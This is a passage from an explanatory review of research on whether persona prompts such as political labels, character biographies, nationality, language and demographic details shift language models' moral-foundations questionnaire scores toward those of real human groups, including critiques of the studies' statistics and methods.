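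The liberal label brought all five scores to within 0.3 of those of real liberals, and the published version marks the differences on fairness and purity as not statistically significant. The conservative label left all five scores 0.44 to 0.80 above those of real conservatives, and all five differences are significant. The biographies moved the liberal and conservative scores further apart. Liberal biographies produced lower scores than real liberals' on the binding foundations, while conservative biographies produced scores more than a point above real conservatives' on all three.

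Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also report the differences as standardized effect sizes (d), which divide a difference by the typical spread of the answers. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.8 large. The conservative label's biggest effects were 0.84 on loyalty and 0.82 on care. The conservative biographies had effects of 2.30 on purity and 2.64 on authority, the largest in the study.

These two figures partly reflect how little the answers varied. The default models differed from liberals on authority by 1.30 points, almost as much as the conservative biographies differed from conservatives, but the effect size was only 1.51. Differences in points are therefore easier to interpret than effect sizes. The significance tests also treat repeated answers from four models as if they came from many separate people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

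Several features of the study limit what it can show about conservatives:

- The models saw only agreement statements and no relevance items. Some of the statements come from the 2009 research and are not in the MFQ-30, such as "If I saw a mother slapping her child, I would be outraged."
- The human answers also date from 2009, and the sample had 1,174 liberals but only 500 conservatives.
- The published comparisons pool the four models, so opposite changes in two models could cancel out.
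- Two of the liberal characters live in Singapore and Vancouver, although the comparison group is American.
- The biographies do not mention political views, and the paper does not make clear whether the prompt added a political label to them.

The paper is also inconsistent about the rating scale, which it describes as 1 to 6 but gives as 0 to 5 in the final prompt. If the models used one scale and the people the other, every difference in the table would be off by one point. That is unlikely, because the "liberal" scores, which appear very close to those of real liberals, would then actually be about a point away on every foundation.

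The stronger effect of the biographies is somewhat surprising, because *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that a user's stated ideology predicted a model's political stance much better than race, gender, age or education did. But the biography in that study described the user, not the character the model was playing. The conservative biographies also combined many traits, including churchgoing, which bears directly on purity and authority.

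### Why the default answers looked conservative

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also compared the models' default answers with their answers under each label. The conservative label significantly changed only the fairness score, lowering it by 0.34, and moved the other four scores by less than 0.2. The liberal label lowered loyalty by 0.76, authority by 1.59 and purity by 1.67. The researchers conclude that the models' default reasoning has something in common with the models' portrayal of conservatism.

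Most other recent evidence suggests that models lean liberal by default. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through political role-play over several turns. The models averaged 16.4 out of 20 on liberal traits and 9.34 on conservative ones, with only 6.14 for deference to authority. The usual MFQ-30 profile without a persona also looks liberal.

The conflict comes partly from how researchers define "close". In the no-persona scores from Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o Mini, one of the four models in the pool, resembles DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o Mini has a liberal pattern, but its ratings are so high that the total absolute difference between its scores and those of American conservatives (4.3) is smaller than for liberals (6.1). Researchers could classify such a model as liberal if they compare patterns, or as conservative if they compare distances.

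Smith-Vaniz and colleagues raise another possibility, that models tend to agree with statements in general. Agreeing with any of the example statements raises a score, so this tendency could explain why the default models scored above both liberals and conservatives on all five foundations.

The models' default profile is higher than a liberal one and also flatter. The default scores exceed liberals' scores by 0.18 on care and by 1.70 on purity, so the models are not simply adding the same amount to every rating, which would preserve the liberal pattern. Their gap between the individualizing and binding foundations is about 1.1 points smaller than among the liberals in the study and only 0.25 points larger than among the conservatives.

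The liberal label is further evidence against a fixed tendency to agree. It lowered purity and authority scores by more than a point and a half on the same statements and scale, so the models could disagree when answering as a liberal. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite tendency in English. Models given questions converted to a yes/no format leaned toward "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. But a model could lean toward "no" on yes/no questions and still lean toward high numbers on a six-point scale.

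A better explanation may be that the model rates a statement highly unless it has a clear reason to reject it. A liberal persona would give it reasons to reject statements about obedience and purity, while the default setting and the conservative persona would not. This would explain why the default and "conservative" answers were so similar. Caution is less likely to be the main cause. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT gave middling answers to controversial statements, such as those about gender roles, but middling answers would not put its average scores above those of conservatives on every foundation.

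The choice of models may matter as much as any of this. Three small or inexpensive chat models and one "uncensored" model are not a good sample of current systems, and a model that rates almost everything equally high would raise and flatten the pooled profile. Separate results for each model would show whether this happened. Including statements where agreement means rejecting a foundation would directly test whether a tendency to agree explains the high ratings.

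### People exaggerate too

People also misjudge conservatives when answering for them. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) asked 2,212 American visitors to a research website to fill in the questionnaire as themselves, as "a typical liberal" or as "a typical conservative". Each perspective had a relevance part and an agreement part, making six versions, and each participant received four at random.

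The participants knew which way the groups differ on each foundation, but they greatly exaggerated the differences. The two imagined groups were 1.41 points apart on average, while real liberals and conservatives were 0.57 apart. Even people who called themselves strongly liberal and strongly conservative were only 0.98 apart.

Liberals exaggerated the difference between the groups most. On the relevance of fairness, they expected a difference of 2.02 points and conservatives expected 0.99, but the real difference was 0.67. People also exaggerated the views of their own side. Conservatives overestimated how much other conservatives care about the binding foundations, and liberals underestimated how much other liberals do.

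Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe the same human sample, so the models in their study can be compared with it. On the agreement statements, people answering as a typical liberal scored 0.19 higher than real liberals on care and 0.34 lower on authority, and were within 0.05 of them on the other three foundations. Models with the liberal label differed from real liberals in nearly the same way, scoring 0.22 higher on care and 0.29 lower on authority.

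People answering as a typical conservative overestimated conservatives' scores on loyalty (by 0.64), authority (0.50) and purity (0.70), and underestimated them on care (0.26) and fairness (0.50). Models given the conservative label scored too high on loyalty, authority and purity by similar amounts, but they also scored too high on care and fairness. They therefore did not reproduce the common stereotype that conservatives care little about suffering or fair treatment. The comparison is approximate because the two papers' human figures do not match exactly. The real difference in purity between liberals and conservatives is 1.41 points in one and 1.04 in the other.

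A formula that Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, take from earlier work on stereotypes makes the difference clearer:

predicted average = (1 + γ) × group's real average − γ × other group's real average

A γ of 0 means the prediction is accurate, and a positive γ means it exaggerates the real difference between the groups. On the purity statements, real conservatives averaged 3.04 and real liberals 1.63, a difference of 1.41. People answering as a typical conservative averaged 3.74, which is 0.70 above the real conservative average. Dividing 0.70 by 1.41 gives a γ of about 0.5, so people exaggerated the difference by about half. Their γ for care is also about 0.5.

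For the models with the conservative label, γ is also about 0.5 on purity but −1.4 on care. A negative value means the answers moved toward the other group. For the conservative biographies, γ is 1.3 on purity and −1.0 on care, so these characters scored as high on care as real liberals. Both results fit a tendency to give high ratings on everything, which would make γ positive on purity and negative on care. Exaggeration alone would make both values positive.

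Still, stereotyping probably plays a part, because the biographies changed the scores in the stereotypical direction. Compared with the models' own defaults, the conservative biographies lowered fairness by 0.68 and care by 0.17, and raised loyalty by 0.47, purity by 0.73 and authority by 0.90. The default care and fairness scores were so high that they remained above those of real conservatives after falling. Both tendencies raise the binding scores, which may be why the largest errors are on authority and purity.

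Some overshoot on these two foundations is expected because the biographies did not describe average conservatives. Many of the characters are older, religious and rural, while Graham and colleagues note that their sample had an unusually large share of people who were only slightly conservative. But a more conservative comparison group would remove only a small part of the difference. The sample's most conservative members scored 0.35 points above conservatives overall on the authority statements and 0.23 points above them on purity, while the biographies overshot by 1.38 on both.

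### Does the prompt ask for an average or a stereotype?

"Answer as a conservative" could mean answering as the average of all conservatives, as one conservative picked at random, or as someone who holds the typical conservative view on every question. Graham and colleagues point out that their participants may have imagined the third, a "party-line prototype", so they compared the answers with the extremes of their sample as well as with the averages.

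The same ambiguity affects models, and it could exaggerate their scores even if they could predict exactly what share of conservatives would give each answer. Suppose 60 percent of conservatives would rate a statement 4 and the other 40 percent would rate it 1. Their average is 2.8, but the most common answer is 4, so a model that always gives the most common answer would overshoot the average by 1.2 points. If this happened on most of the purity statements, the model would appear far stricter than the average conservative, even though each of its answers would be the most common one among conservatives.

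Models vary less than people. In the sample used by Graham and colleagues, conservatives' scores on the purity statements had a standard deviation of 1.01. When the "conservative" models in Münker's study answered the same item repeatedly, their answers had an average variance of 0.237, or a standard deviation of about 0.5. Their answers were more like those of one person with fairly settled views than those of a group of people who disagree. Averaging 50 runs of such a model precisely estimates that one character's answers but provides little information about the group.

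Jeoung and colleagues describe another way to overshoot, the representativeness heuristic. People judge a trait to be typical of a group when it is more common there than elsewhere, even if few members have it. Red hair seems typically Irish because about 10 percent of Irish people have it, compared with less than 2 percent of people worldwide. Strict views about chastity could likewise seem typically conservative because few liberals hold them, even if most conservatives don't either.

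Jeoung and colleagues tested models for this kind of exaggeration using questions from a long-running American election survey. One asks where the respondent stands between government and private health insurance, on a scale from 1 to 7. People had answered for themselves, and both people and models had estimated where the Democratic and Republican parties stand. The models, which included GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B, exaggerated the parties' positions compared with both the answers of the parties' own supporters and people's estimates.

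The comparison with supporters is not entirely fair, because a party's position can differ from the average view of its voters. The comparison with people's estimates avoids this problem, because models and people answered the same question. It suggests that models can exaggerate political differences more than people do, at least on policy.

Jeoung and colleagues reduced the exaggeration, but did not remove it, by changing the prompt. They tried explaining the representativeness heuristic before asking the question, asking the model to revise its first answer in light of that explanation, and asking for reasons. Neither Münker nor Smith-Vaniz and colleagues asked for the average rating among conservatives, so their results don't show whether a model is wrong about conservatives or is playing a particularly typical one.

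## What happens when a model is told it comes from a particular country?

A model's scores usually change when the prompt gives it a nationality, but they often stay far from those of people who live in that country. In the best-controlled study, giving 20 models a Chinese identity made their answers slightly more like those of Chinese people, but as a group the models' answers were still closer to those of Americans.

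A persona can change a model's scores without bringing them close to those of real people. Suppose people in some country average 4.0 on purity, and a model with no persona scores 2.5. A persona that lowers the score to 2.0 moves it the wrong way. One that raises it to 2.8 moves it the right way but leaves most of the gap, and one that raises it to 4.8 overshoots, as the conservative biographies did on the binding scores. A statistical test that finds differences between personas shows that the scores changed, but not whether they got closer to those of real people.

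### Estimating a country's average answers

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked models for the average answers of people in each of 48 countries, instead of telling them to play a person from that country. This removes the ambiguity in the political prompts.

Researchers asked several versions of OpenAI's models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would answer the MFQ-2. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass, and the results reveal a key blind spot*, reports that they repeated each question ten times and collected 103,680 answers. Asking one model 36 items for 48 countries ten times produces 17,280 answers, so the total presumably covers six model versions. The human answers came from 90,802 people, and the researchers weighted them to match each country's population by age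 and sex.

The models tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. They also overestimated the overall moral concern of people in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. According to Dolan, the models overestimated care and authority in Western countries and underestimated equality and purity in most countries.

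To measure the total error for a country, the researchers used Euclidean distance:

d = √Σ (m − h)²

Here m is the model's estimate for a foundation, h is the human average, and the sum runs over the six foundations. The distance measures the size of a model's error but not its direction, so estimates that are all 0.5 too high and estimates that are all 0.5 too low both give a distance of 1.22. The distance was largest for countries in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa.

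Most models also score high on care and low on purity when given no persona. They may therefore start from their usual answers and adjust them too little for each country. This can't be the whole explanation, because it would not make them overestimate authority in Western countries. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, suspects biases in the training data and in the later training that turns models into chatbots. He also suggests that estimates may be more accurate for countries with a freer press, such as Sweden and the Netherlands.

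The human participants also answered online, so they may be more educated and more internationally connected than their compatriots. But the researchers found the same pattern as with the MFQ-2 when they used data from 63 countries and a questionnaire based on a different theory, which treats morality as a set of strategies for cooperation.

Estimating a country's average is a different task from answering as one of its citizens. A survey can show that an estimate is wrong. A model told "You are from Morocco" has to give one person's answers, and since Moroccans disagree, many different answers would be realistic. A model could estimate the Moroccan average well and still answer much like the default assistant when it plays a Moroccan. The errors that Zewail and colleagues found are therefore evidence of how well the models can describe each country, but not of how far a persona would move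 the models' own answers.

### Twenty models with a Chinese or American identity

Haslett and colleagues tested one-sentence personas that gave models a Chinese or American identity. With no persona, all 20 models answered the MFQ-2 more like Americans than like Chinese people. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average similarity to individual Americans was 0.175 higher than to individual Chinese people. In this comparison, the researchers found no evidence that the ten Chinese models were closer to Chinese people than the American models were.

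The personas helped very little. A persona that matched a person's nationality raised the model's similarity to that person by an average of 0.014, compared with one that did not. Replacing the American persona with the Chinese one therefore makes a model about 0.014 more similar to Chinese people and 0.014 less similar to Americans, which narrows the gap in its similarity to the two groups from about 0.19 to 0.16.

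The corresponding effect of language was 0.017. A model given an American persona and a questionnaire in English would be about 0.21 more similar to Americans than to Chinese people. With a Chinese persona and a questionnaire in Chinese, it would still be about 0.14 more similar to Americans. The last two figures are rough because they combine results from two of the study's regressions and assume the effects add up.

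Both effects are highly statistically significant (p < 10⁻¹⁵), but this is because the study had a lot of data, not because the effects are large. It compared more than a thousand people with 20 models in several conditions, which is enough to detect a difference of a few thousandths.

Personas worked better when the model came from the country named in the persona. In the regression, a persona matching people's country raised the model's similarity to them by about 0.021 if the model also came from that country, and by 0.008 if it did not. Chinese companies' models may have seen more text showing how Chinese people answer, but the study did not test this.

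Care explains more of the gap than any other foundation. When the researchers removed the six care items, the gap narrowed by 0.056, almost a third. Removing the loyalty or authority items widened it. Both Americans and the models rated the care items highest, while Chinese respondents gave them only average ratings. To resemble Chinese respondents, a model would have to give care less priority. Haslett and colleagues point out that companies commonly train models to be harmless, which is close to what the care items measure, and this training may make that change difficult.

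Nationality labels had a somewhat larger effect on the World Values Survey questions about which acts are justifiable. A matching persona raised similarity by 0.038 and a matching language by 0.042, but the gap in favor of Americans was also larger, at 0.278.

### Why Chinese respondents resemble each other so little

Haslett and colleagues also measured how similar each person's ratings were to the average ratings of each nationality. Oddly, on the MFQ-2, the Chinese average was slightly more similar to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese people's ratings.

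Americans can correlate more strongly with the Chinese average than Chinese people do if individual Chinese people follow their group's pattern only loosely. As an invented example, suppose individual Americans have a correlation of 0.5 with the American average, individual Chinese people have a correlation of 0.2 with the Chinese average, and the two averages have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. If Americans resemble the Chinese average only through what it shares with the American average, their correlation with it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is higher than the 0.2 for Chinese people.

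Chinese respondents might follow a common pattern loosely because they disagree more about which moral concerns matter most. Haslett and colleagues take the result as a reminder that values vary within a society. Alternatively, many respondents may have rated most items about the same, so that standardizing magnified small and partly random differences.

In either case, a model that perfectly reproduced the Chinese average would still look slightly American on this measure, so the fair comparison is with the Chinese average's gap rather than with zero. The researchers made this comparison and found that all 20 models had a substantially larger gap than the Chinese average did. The models do resemble Americans, but part of the 0.175 comes from the measure.

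### Six open models and 19 populations

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, used more countries and fewer models. He gave the MFQ-2 to a small and a large model each from Meta (Llama), Mistral and Alibaba (Qwen). Each model answered 50 times for each of 19 populations, with a short persona that named little more than the place. Münker compared the answers with those of the people Atari and colleagues had surveyed.

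He concludes that different country personas often give statistically indistinguishable answers, but his published p-values fit that conclusion for only one of the six models. The table below counts the items on which the country made a significant difference (p < 0.05).

| Model | Items with a significant difference | Items with a test result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33 | 36 |
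| Mistral 123B | 32 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 36 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 35 |

Chance would produce about two significant results in 36 tests, so Mistral 7B may not have responded to the country at all, but the other five models clearly did. Llama 3.3 70B has no result for 13 items, including all six care items. The paper's explanation in the text is that the answers hardly varied, but in the table's caption it is that there were too few valid answers.

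These tests show that most of the models' scores changed, but not whether they became more like those of people from the assigned country, such as whether the Japanese persona's scores moved closer to Japanese people's. Münker's graphs suggest that at least one model's scores changed too little. People's scores differed most between countries on loyalty, authority and purity, but Llama 3.1 8B's loyalty and authority scores were similar for every country.

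It is harder to tell how closely the models matched people, because the paper mislabels its measure or leaves out part of it. The paper reports a "mean absolute difference" for each model and country. Some of these values are above 4, up to 4.79, even though two ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 can't differ by more than 4.

The values are probably averages of squared differences, which can be as high as 16. If so, Qwen2.5 7B, the model closest to real people, was typically off by about 0.9 points (a value of 0.817), and Mistral 7B by about 1.9 points (3.487). If the values were instead sums over the six foundations, Qwen2.5 7B would be within 0.14 points of real people on the average foundation. That would be implausibly accurate for such a small model and would contradict Münker's conclusion that the models represent cultures poorly.

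A larger value means a worse match under either interpretation. The next table lists the values for seven of the populations, with Mistral 7B shown separately from the average of the other five models.

| Population | Other five models | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 0.84 | 3.24 |
| Nigeria | 0.84 | 3.74 |
| Egypt | 0.89 | 4.79 |
| France | 0.92 | 3.74 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.97 | 4.68 |
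| New Zealand | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| Japan | 3.22 | 1.71 |

Münker's figures do not support his claim that the models represent Western populations better than non-Western ones. For the other five models, the five African populations average 0.90 and the five European ones 1.17, where lower is a better match. Japan is the worst match by far, and New Zealand is a worse match than any African or Middle Eastern country.

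This also seems to contradict the finding that GPT models are least accurate for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The likely explanation is that Münker's measure depends heavily on how high people's and models' ratings are overall. Egypt is the worst match for Mistral 7B and one of the best for the other models, while Japan is the reverse. That would happen if Mistral 7B generally gave low ratings, the other models gave high ones, and Egyptians gave higher ratings than Japanese people. A model that rates everything highly would then match Egypt well even with no information about Egyptian values.

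The results from Zewail and colleagues fit this explanation. The GPT models underestimated moral concern in Nigeria and Morocco. A good match with one country is therefore weak evidence that a persona works. A stronger test would check whether a model's Egyptian persona matches Egyptians' ratings more closely than its Japanese persona does.

Larger models were not reliably closer to people either. Mistral's larger model was much closer than its smaller one, but the smaller Llama and Qwen models were closer than their larger counterparts.

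### Personas described by their values

When a prompt only names a country, the model has to fill in the values itself. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), the prompt includes a long description that supplies those values.

Greco and colleagues chose ten attitudes from the World Values Survey, such as religiosity, national pride, trust in other people and tolerance of outgroups. Each has two to four levels, which gives 93,312 combinations. For every combination, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B wrote a character description, averaging about 420 words, that gives a name, an occupation and a country and explains how each attitude shows in daily life. The model then answered the MFQ-2 as each character.

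These personas changed some scores a lot. Loyalty averaged 2.77 for characters who were not at all proud of their country and 4.61 for those who were very proud. Purity rose from 2.55 for characters to whom religion was not at all important to 4.09 for those to whom it was quite important. Authority was 3.64 for characters who wanted children to be independent and imaginative, compared with 4.49 for those who preferred obedience and faith.

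Care changed less. Its largest difference was between characters who put economic and physical security first (4.14) and those who put freedom and self-expression first (4.82). Equality rose from 1.81 to 2.76 between the same two groups, about half the change in loyalty, although Greco and colleagues describe both care and equality as largely unaffected by culture.

The experiment's design partly explains the large shifts. Describing a character as very proud of their country nearly tells the model how to answer the MFQ-2 items about defending one's country and teaching children to be loyal to it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply a stated attitude to closely related questions, but not that it knows which attitudes are common in a given country.

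The descriptions are also only loosely linked to real countries, because the model assigned each character's country. It assigned 17.5 percent of them to the United States and only 0.23 percent to China. The design also gives equal weight to every combination of attitudes, even those that are rare among real people.

Greco and colleagues compared the characters' answers to 36 World Values Survey questions with those of people matched on continent, type of area and level of education. The average agreement was 0.79, where 1 means identical distributions of answers. Without the model's score with no persona, it is hard to know how much the descriptions contributed. The study did not compare the MFQ-2 scores with human ones.

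The main pattern also appeared in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, where loyalty was linked most consistently to national pride and purity to religiosity, although they differed in which attitudes were linked to care.

### Changing the language instead of the persona

Researchers can also translate the questionnaire without assigning the model an identity. If a model learned the values of each language's speakers along with the language, a Japanese questionnaire might produce scores similar to those of Japanese respondents.

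Language can change the scores a lot. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, 100 times in each, using the official translations. The table shows average scores on care and purity in four of the languages.

| Model | Care: English | French | Spanish | Arabic | Purity: English | French | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
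| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.92 | 4.99 | 3.90 | 3.60 | 3.18 | 3.64 | 2.74 | 2.83 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.90 | 4.60 | 4.18 | 3.92 | 3.35 | 3.44 | 2.80 | 3.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.12 | 5.00 | 3.03 | 3.72 | 2.67 | 2.70 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Mistral NeMo | 3.36 | 4.43 | 3.99 | 2.44 | 2.61 | 3.39 | 2.21 | 1.82 |

Some of these differences are too large to be cultural. Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.00 on care in French and 3.03 in Spanish. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower in Spanish than in French on all six foundations, with the largest gap, 1.82 points, on loyalty. American liberals and conservatives do not differ by that much on any foundation in Iyer and colleagues' data, even though the MFQ-30 scale used there has a wider range.

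The direction of the change also differs between models. Giving the questionnaire in Arabic instead of English raised purity scores in GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 8B but lowered them in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral NeMo. If all four models were adopting the values of Arabic speakers, their scores should have moved the same way.

Aksoy reports that purity scores were higher in the Western languages (English, French, Spanish and Russian) than in the others for all four models. But the summary table swaps the two averages for GPT-4o Mini. Averaging its scores for the individual languages gives 3.21 for the Western languages and 3.47 for the others.

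The instructions may account for some of the differences. Aksoy told the models not to use words such as "cannot" and "however" and not to write negative sentences about the subject of the prompt. These rules could discourage the models from answering "Does not describe me at all", which would raise the scores. Native speakers checked the machine translations, but the rules may still have been stronger in some languages than in others.

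Aksoy compared the models with a sample of 100 human responses in each of six languages. GPT-4o Mini did not differ significantly from people on loyalty or authority, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly on loyalty or proportionality. But these tests pooled the languages, so scores too high in one language could cancel scores too low in another. When Aksoy looked at the languages separately, the models were closest to people in English and further from them in Arabic and Japanese.

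Even a close match would be hard to interpret, because several countries can share a language. The 19 populations in Atari and colleagues' survey include New Zealand, Ireland and Nigeria, where many people speak English, and five Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. A prompt in Spanish doesn't specify whether the model should answer like a Mexican or an Argentine.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, also found that models' profiles change with the language. In an appendix, they gave models the older Moral Foundations Questionnaire in several languages and averaged the answers over different wordings of the prompt. They warn that the scores may be sensitive to the prompt and may not reflect stable values. Only the general finding is usable because, according to a note in the appendix, the graph and the descriptions of individual languages come from an earlier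 set of languages.

The older questionnaire works poorly for this purpose even with people. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality research, describes a study of 27 countries in which the expected five-foundation structure did not fit the answers. Two language versions may therefore measure somewhat different things, so a difference in scores between them might not reflect a difference in values.

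Farid and colleagues' main experiments provide further evidence that prompting a model in a language does not make it adopt the values of that language's speakers. They took moral dilemmas that people had judged in their own languages and tested whether those people's MFQ-2 scores predicted the models' choices. Care scores did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi no foundation did. This is an indirect test, because a model could reproduce a population's average scores even if its choices did not follow differences between individuals.

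Zewail and colleagues ran a more direct test in a follow-up to their country estimates. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, using questionnaires in local languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. They then asked the models for estimates in the same languages, so each prompt specified both the country and the language. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations.

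## Do age, gender, occupation or a life story move the scores?

Age, gender and social class seem to change a model's moral judgments only slightly. Details that state or clearly imply someone's values, such as a political label or strong religious faith, change them much more. This evidence is less direct than the evidence on political and national personas, because much of it comes from moral dilemmas and personality tests, and the studies that do use the MFQ change many details at once.

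### Two hundred random personas

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) argue in *When Prompting Fails to Sway* that personas have little effect. They gave the MFQ-30 and a 57-item questionnaire about personal values to seven models: three versions of Claude 3, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3. They ran the tests between April and June 2024, and current models may behave differently.

The researchers built each persona by picking details at random from lists covering age, sex, income, education, occupation, marital status, children, ethnic group, religion, and countries of birth and residence. One persona is a divorced 33-year-old Black Muslim man who was born in Macao, lives in Italy, owns or manages a farm, has the highest income level and never went beyond early childhood education. The descriptions do not mention politics. Each model answered every question as 200 such personas, and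 the researchers then repeated the test with two new sets of 200.

On average, a model chose the same one of six options for a question about 60 percent of the time, and for some questions more than 95 percent of the time. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o strongly agreed in over 90 percent of cases that hurting a defenseless animal is one of the worst things a person can do, but only in about half that all children need to learn respect for authority. Each model's average answers also hardly changed from one set of personas to the next, with correlations of about 0.99. Lee and colleagues call this "inertia" and conclude that personas do not override a built-in preference for avoiding harm and for fairness.

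The clustering of answers supports this conclusion better than the correlations do. But real people would also mostly agree about hurting animals, and without a human sample, it is unclear how much clustering is too much.

The foundation scores also suggest that the personas had an effect. Averaged over each set of 200 personas, GPT-4o scored care and fairness about 1.0 point above the binding foundations. When Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o with no persona, the gap was 2.2 points. Adding personas, most of whom had a religion, may have roughly halved the gap, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and perhaps different versions of the model.

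### How a stable average can hide large differences

Two sets of personas can have a correlation of 0.99 even if the personas within each set answer differently. The invented example below has two sets of two personas.

| Persona | Care | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Devout grandmother | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Atheist student | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| **Average of first set** | **4.5** | **2.5** |
| Monk | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Nightclub owner | 4.6 | 0.2 |
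| **Average of second set** | **4.5** | **2.5** |

The two averages are identical, although the personas in each set differ by at least four points on purity. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that personas make no difference to this model.

With 200 personas in each set, the averages will nearly always agree. The expected correlation between two random sets is roughly

r = V / (V + s²/n)

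where V is the variance of the average ratings from one item to another, s is the standard deviation of the personas' ratings of the same item, and n is the number of personas in each set. Suppose the items' averages have a standard deviation of 0.9, so V is 0.81, and the personas differ on each item by a standard deviation of a full point. With 200 personas, the correlation is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.005), or 0.99. Two random samples of 200 people would also give a correlation close to 1.

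Lee and colleagues also found that the variance of the scores fell as they added more personas, which they take as a sign of deep tendencies in the models. But an average varies less as more answers go into it, whatever the individual answers are.

Personas can differ greatly in how they affect scores. Of the 100 that Costa and colleagues used, one raised authority and purity scores averaged across all the models, while another lowered scores on most of the foundations.

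### Demographic details compared with ideology and personality

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* separates the effects of different persona details, though it used moral dilemmas and not the MFQ. The researchers took 131 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing cases on which human judges had split evenly. Four models took on 500 personas, each with an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality, and rated each dispute from 1 (the poster is to blame) to 5 (the others are to blame).

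Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas most. Age had a smaller but statistically significant effect in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Gender and country had significant effects only in GPT-4o. Social class had no significant effect in any of these three models, even though the prompt told them to let their judgment reflect every aspect of the persona, including class.

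The comparison favors personality, however, because the prompt described it in a full paragraph but gave age as a number and class in two words. The high-agreeableness paragraph describes someone generous and sympathetic who tries to do the right thing, while the low-agreeableness one mentions immorality and selfishness. The openness paragraphs specify liberal or conservative views. Some of the "personality" effect may therefore come from these moral and political statements. This objection does not apply to ideology, which had only a short label such as "authoritarian-right".

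A persona's role in the dispute affected the ratings more than its background did. In a separate test with 100 of the personas, GPT-4o's average rating was 2.72 when it judged as an outsider, 3.30 when it imagined being the author and 1.82 when it imagined being the author's opponent. Llama 4 Maverick's ratings also shifted by about 1.5 points between the author and opponent roles.

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) also found weak demographic effects. They had five models judge a doctor who learns of a colleague's fraudulent billing and either reports it or stays silent. The models answered as Germans of various ages, some of them students. A difference of 15.7 years in the persona's age changed the ratings by at most 0.22 on a six-point scale, and usually by less than 0.10. The doctor's decision had a much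 larger effect, with reporting the fraud raising the models' ratings of the doctor's character by 0.6 to 2.6 points.

Small effects of age would be a failure of role-play only if people's judgments varied more with age than the models' do. Wu and Dreher could not check this because the human data they used did not include each participant's age.

### Simulated people who are too similar

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused the 131 Reddit disputes and found almost no effect of ideology. They tested eight models, mostly open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,144 personas. Each persona had 26 attributes, including occupation, hobbies, medical history and physical appearance.

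A persona's political ideology explained between 0.2 and 0.5 percent of the variation in the answers to a dispute, depending on the model. This is close to nothing, because four ideology labels assigned at random to 1,144 personas would appear to explain 0.26 percent (3/1,143) by chance.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. Xiao and colleagues used mostly smaller models, and ideology was one of 26 attributes instead of one of six. They also asked for only a number, whereas the earlier prompt required about 250 words of reasoning that reflected the persona's identity. Reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the conflict, since turning off Qwen3-32B's step-by-step thinking made little difference. Both prompts included an instruction to judge as an impartial observer, which may have weakened the personas.

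Xiao and colleagues mainly study what they call persona collapse, in which many different personas produce a few similar patterns of answers. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas on 17 of the 131 disputes. The researchers also gave the models a personality test and compared the answers with those of 2,058 Americans. The share of these people who had at least one simulated persona with similar answers ranged from 6 to 80 percent between models, and increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did little to close the gap.

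Varied answers do not prove that a model is using its personas either. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model fine-tuned for role-play, used nearly the whole five-point scale on the disputes, but ideology explained only 0.3 percent of the variation. The models also wrote three introductions for each persona. About 83 percent of the variation in writing style for MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, was between introductions for the same persona.

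These introductions give some idea of which persona details a model uses. On average, the models mentioned gender in 89 percent of the introductions, country in 86 percent, politics in 57 percent, age in 30 percent and social class in 23 percent. The researchers' keyword search would miss class conveyed indirectly, for example through a job or neighborhood.

Personality labels exaggerated differences on the personality test. In the models that followed these labels most faithfully, personas described as high or low on a trait scored at least 7.7 standard deviations apart on average. Xiao and colleagues compare this with typical differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between groups of people, but those groups are not sorted by the trait itself. A fairer comparison is between the top and bottom thirds of the population, which are about 4 standard deviations apart on the same measure if the trait is normally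 distributed. The models' differences were still much larger. The same model can therefore produce nearly identical scores for different personas on one task and extremely different scores on another, depending on how closely the persona description matches the question.

### Personas based on real executives

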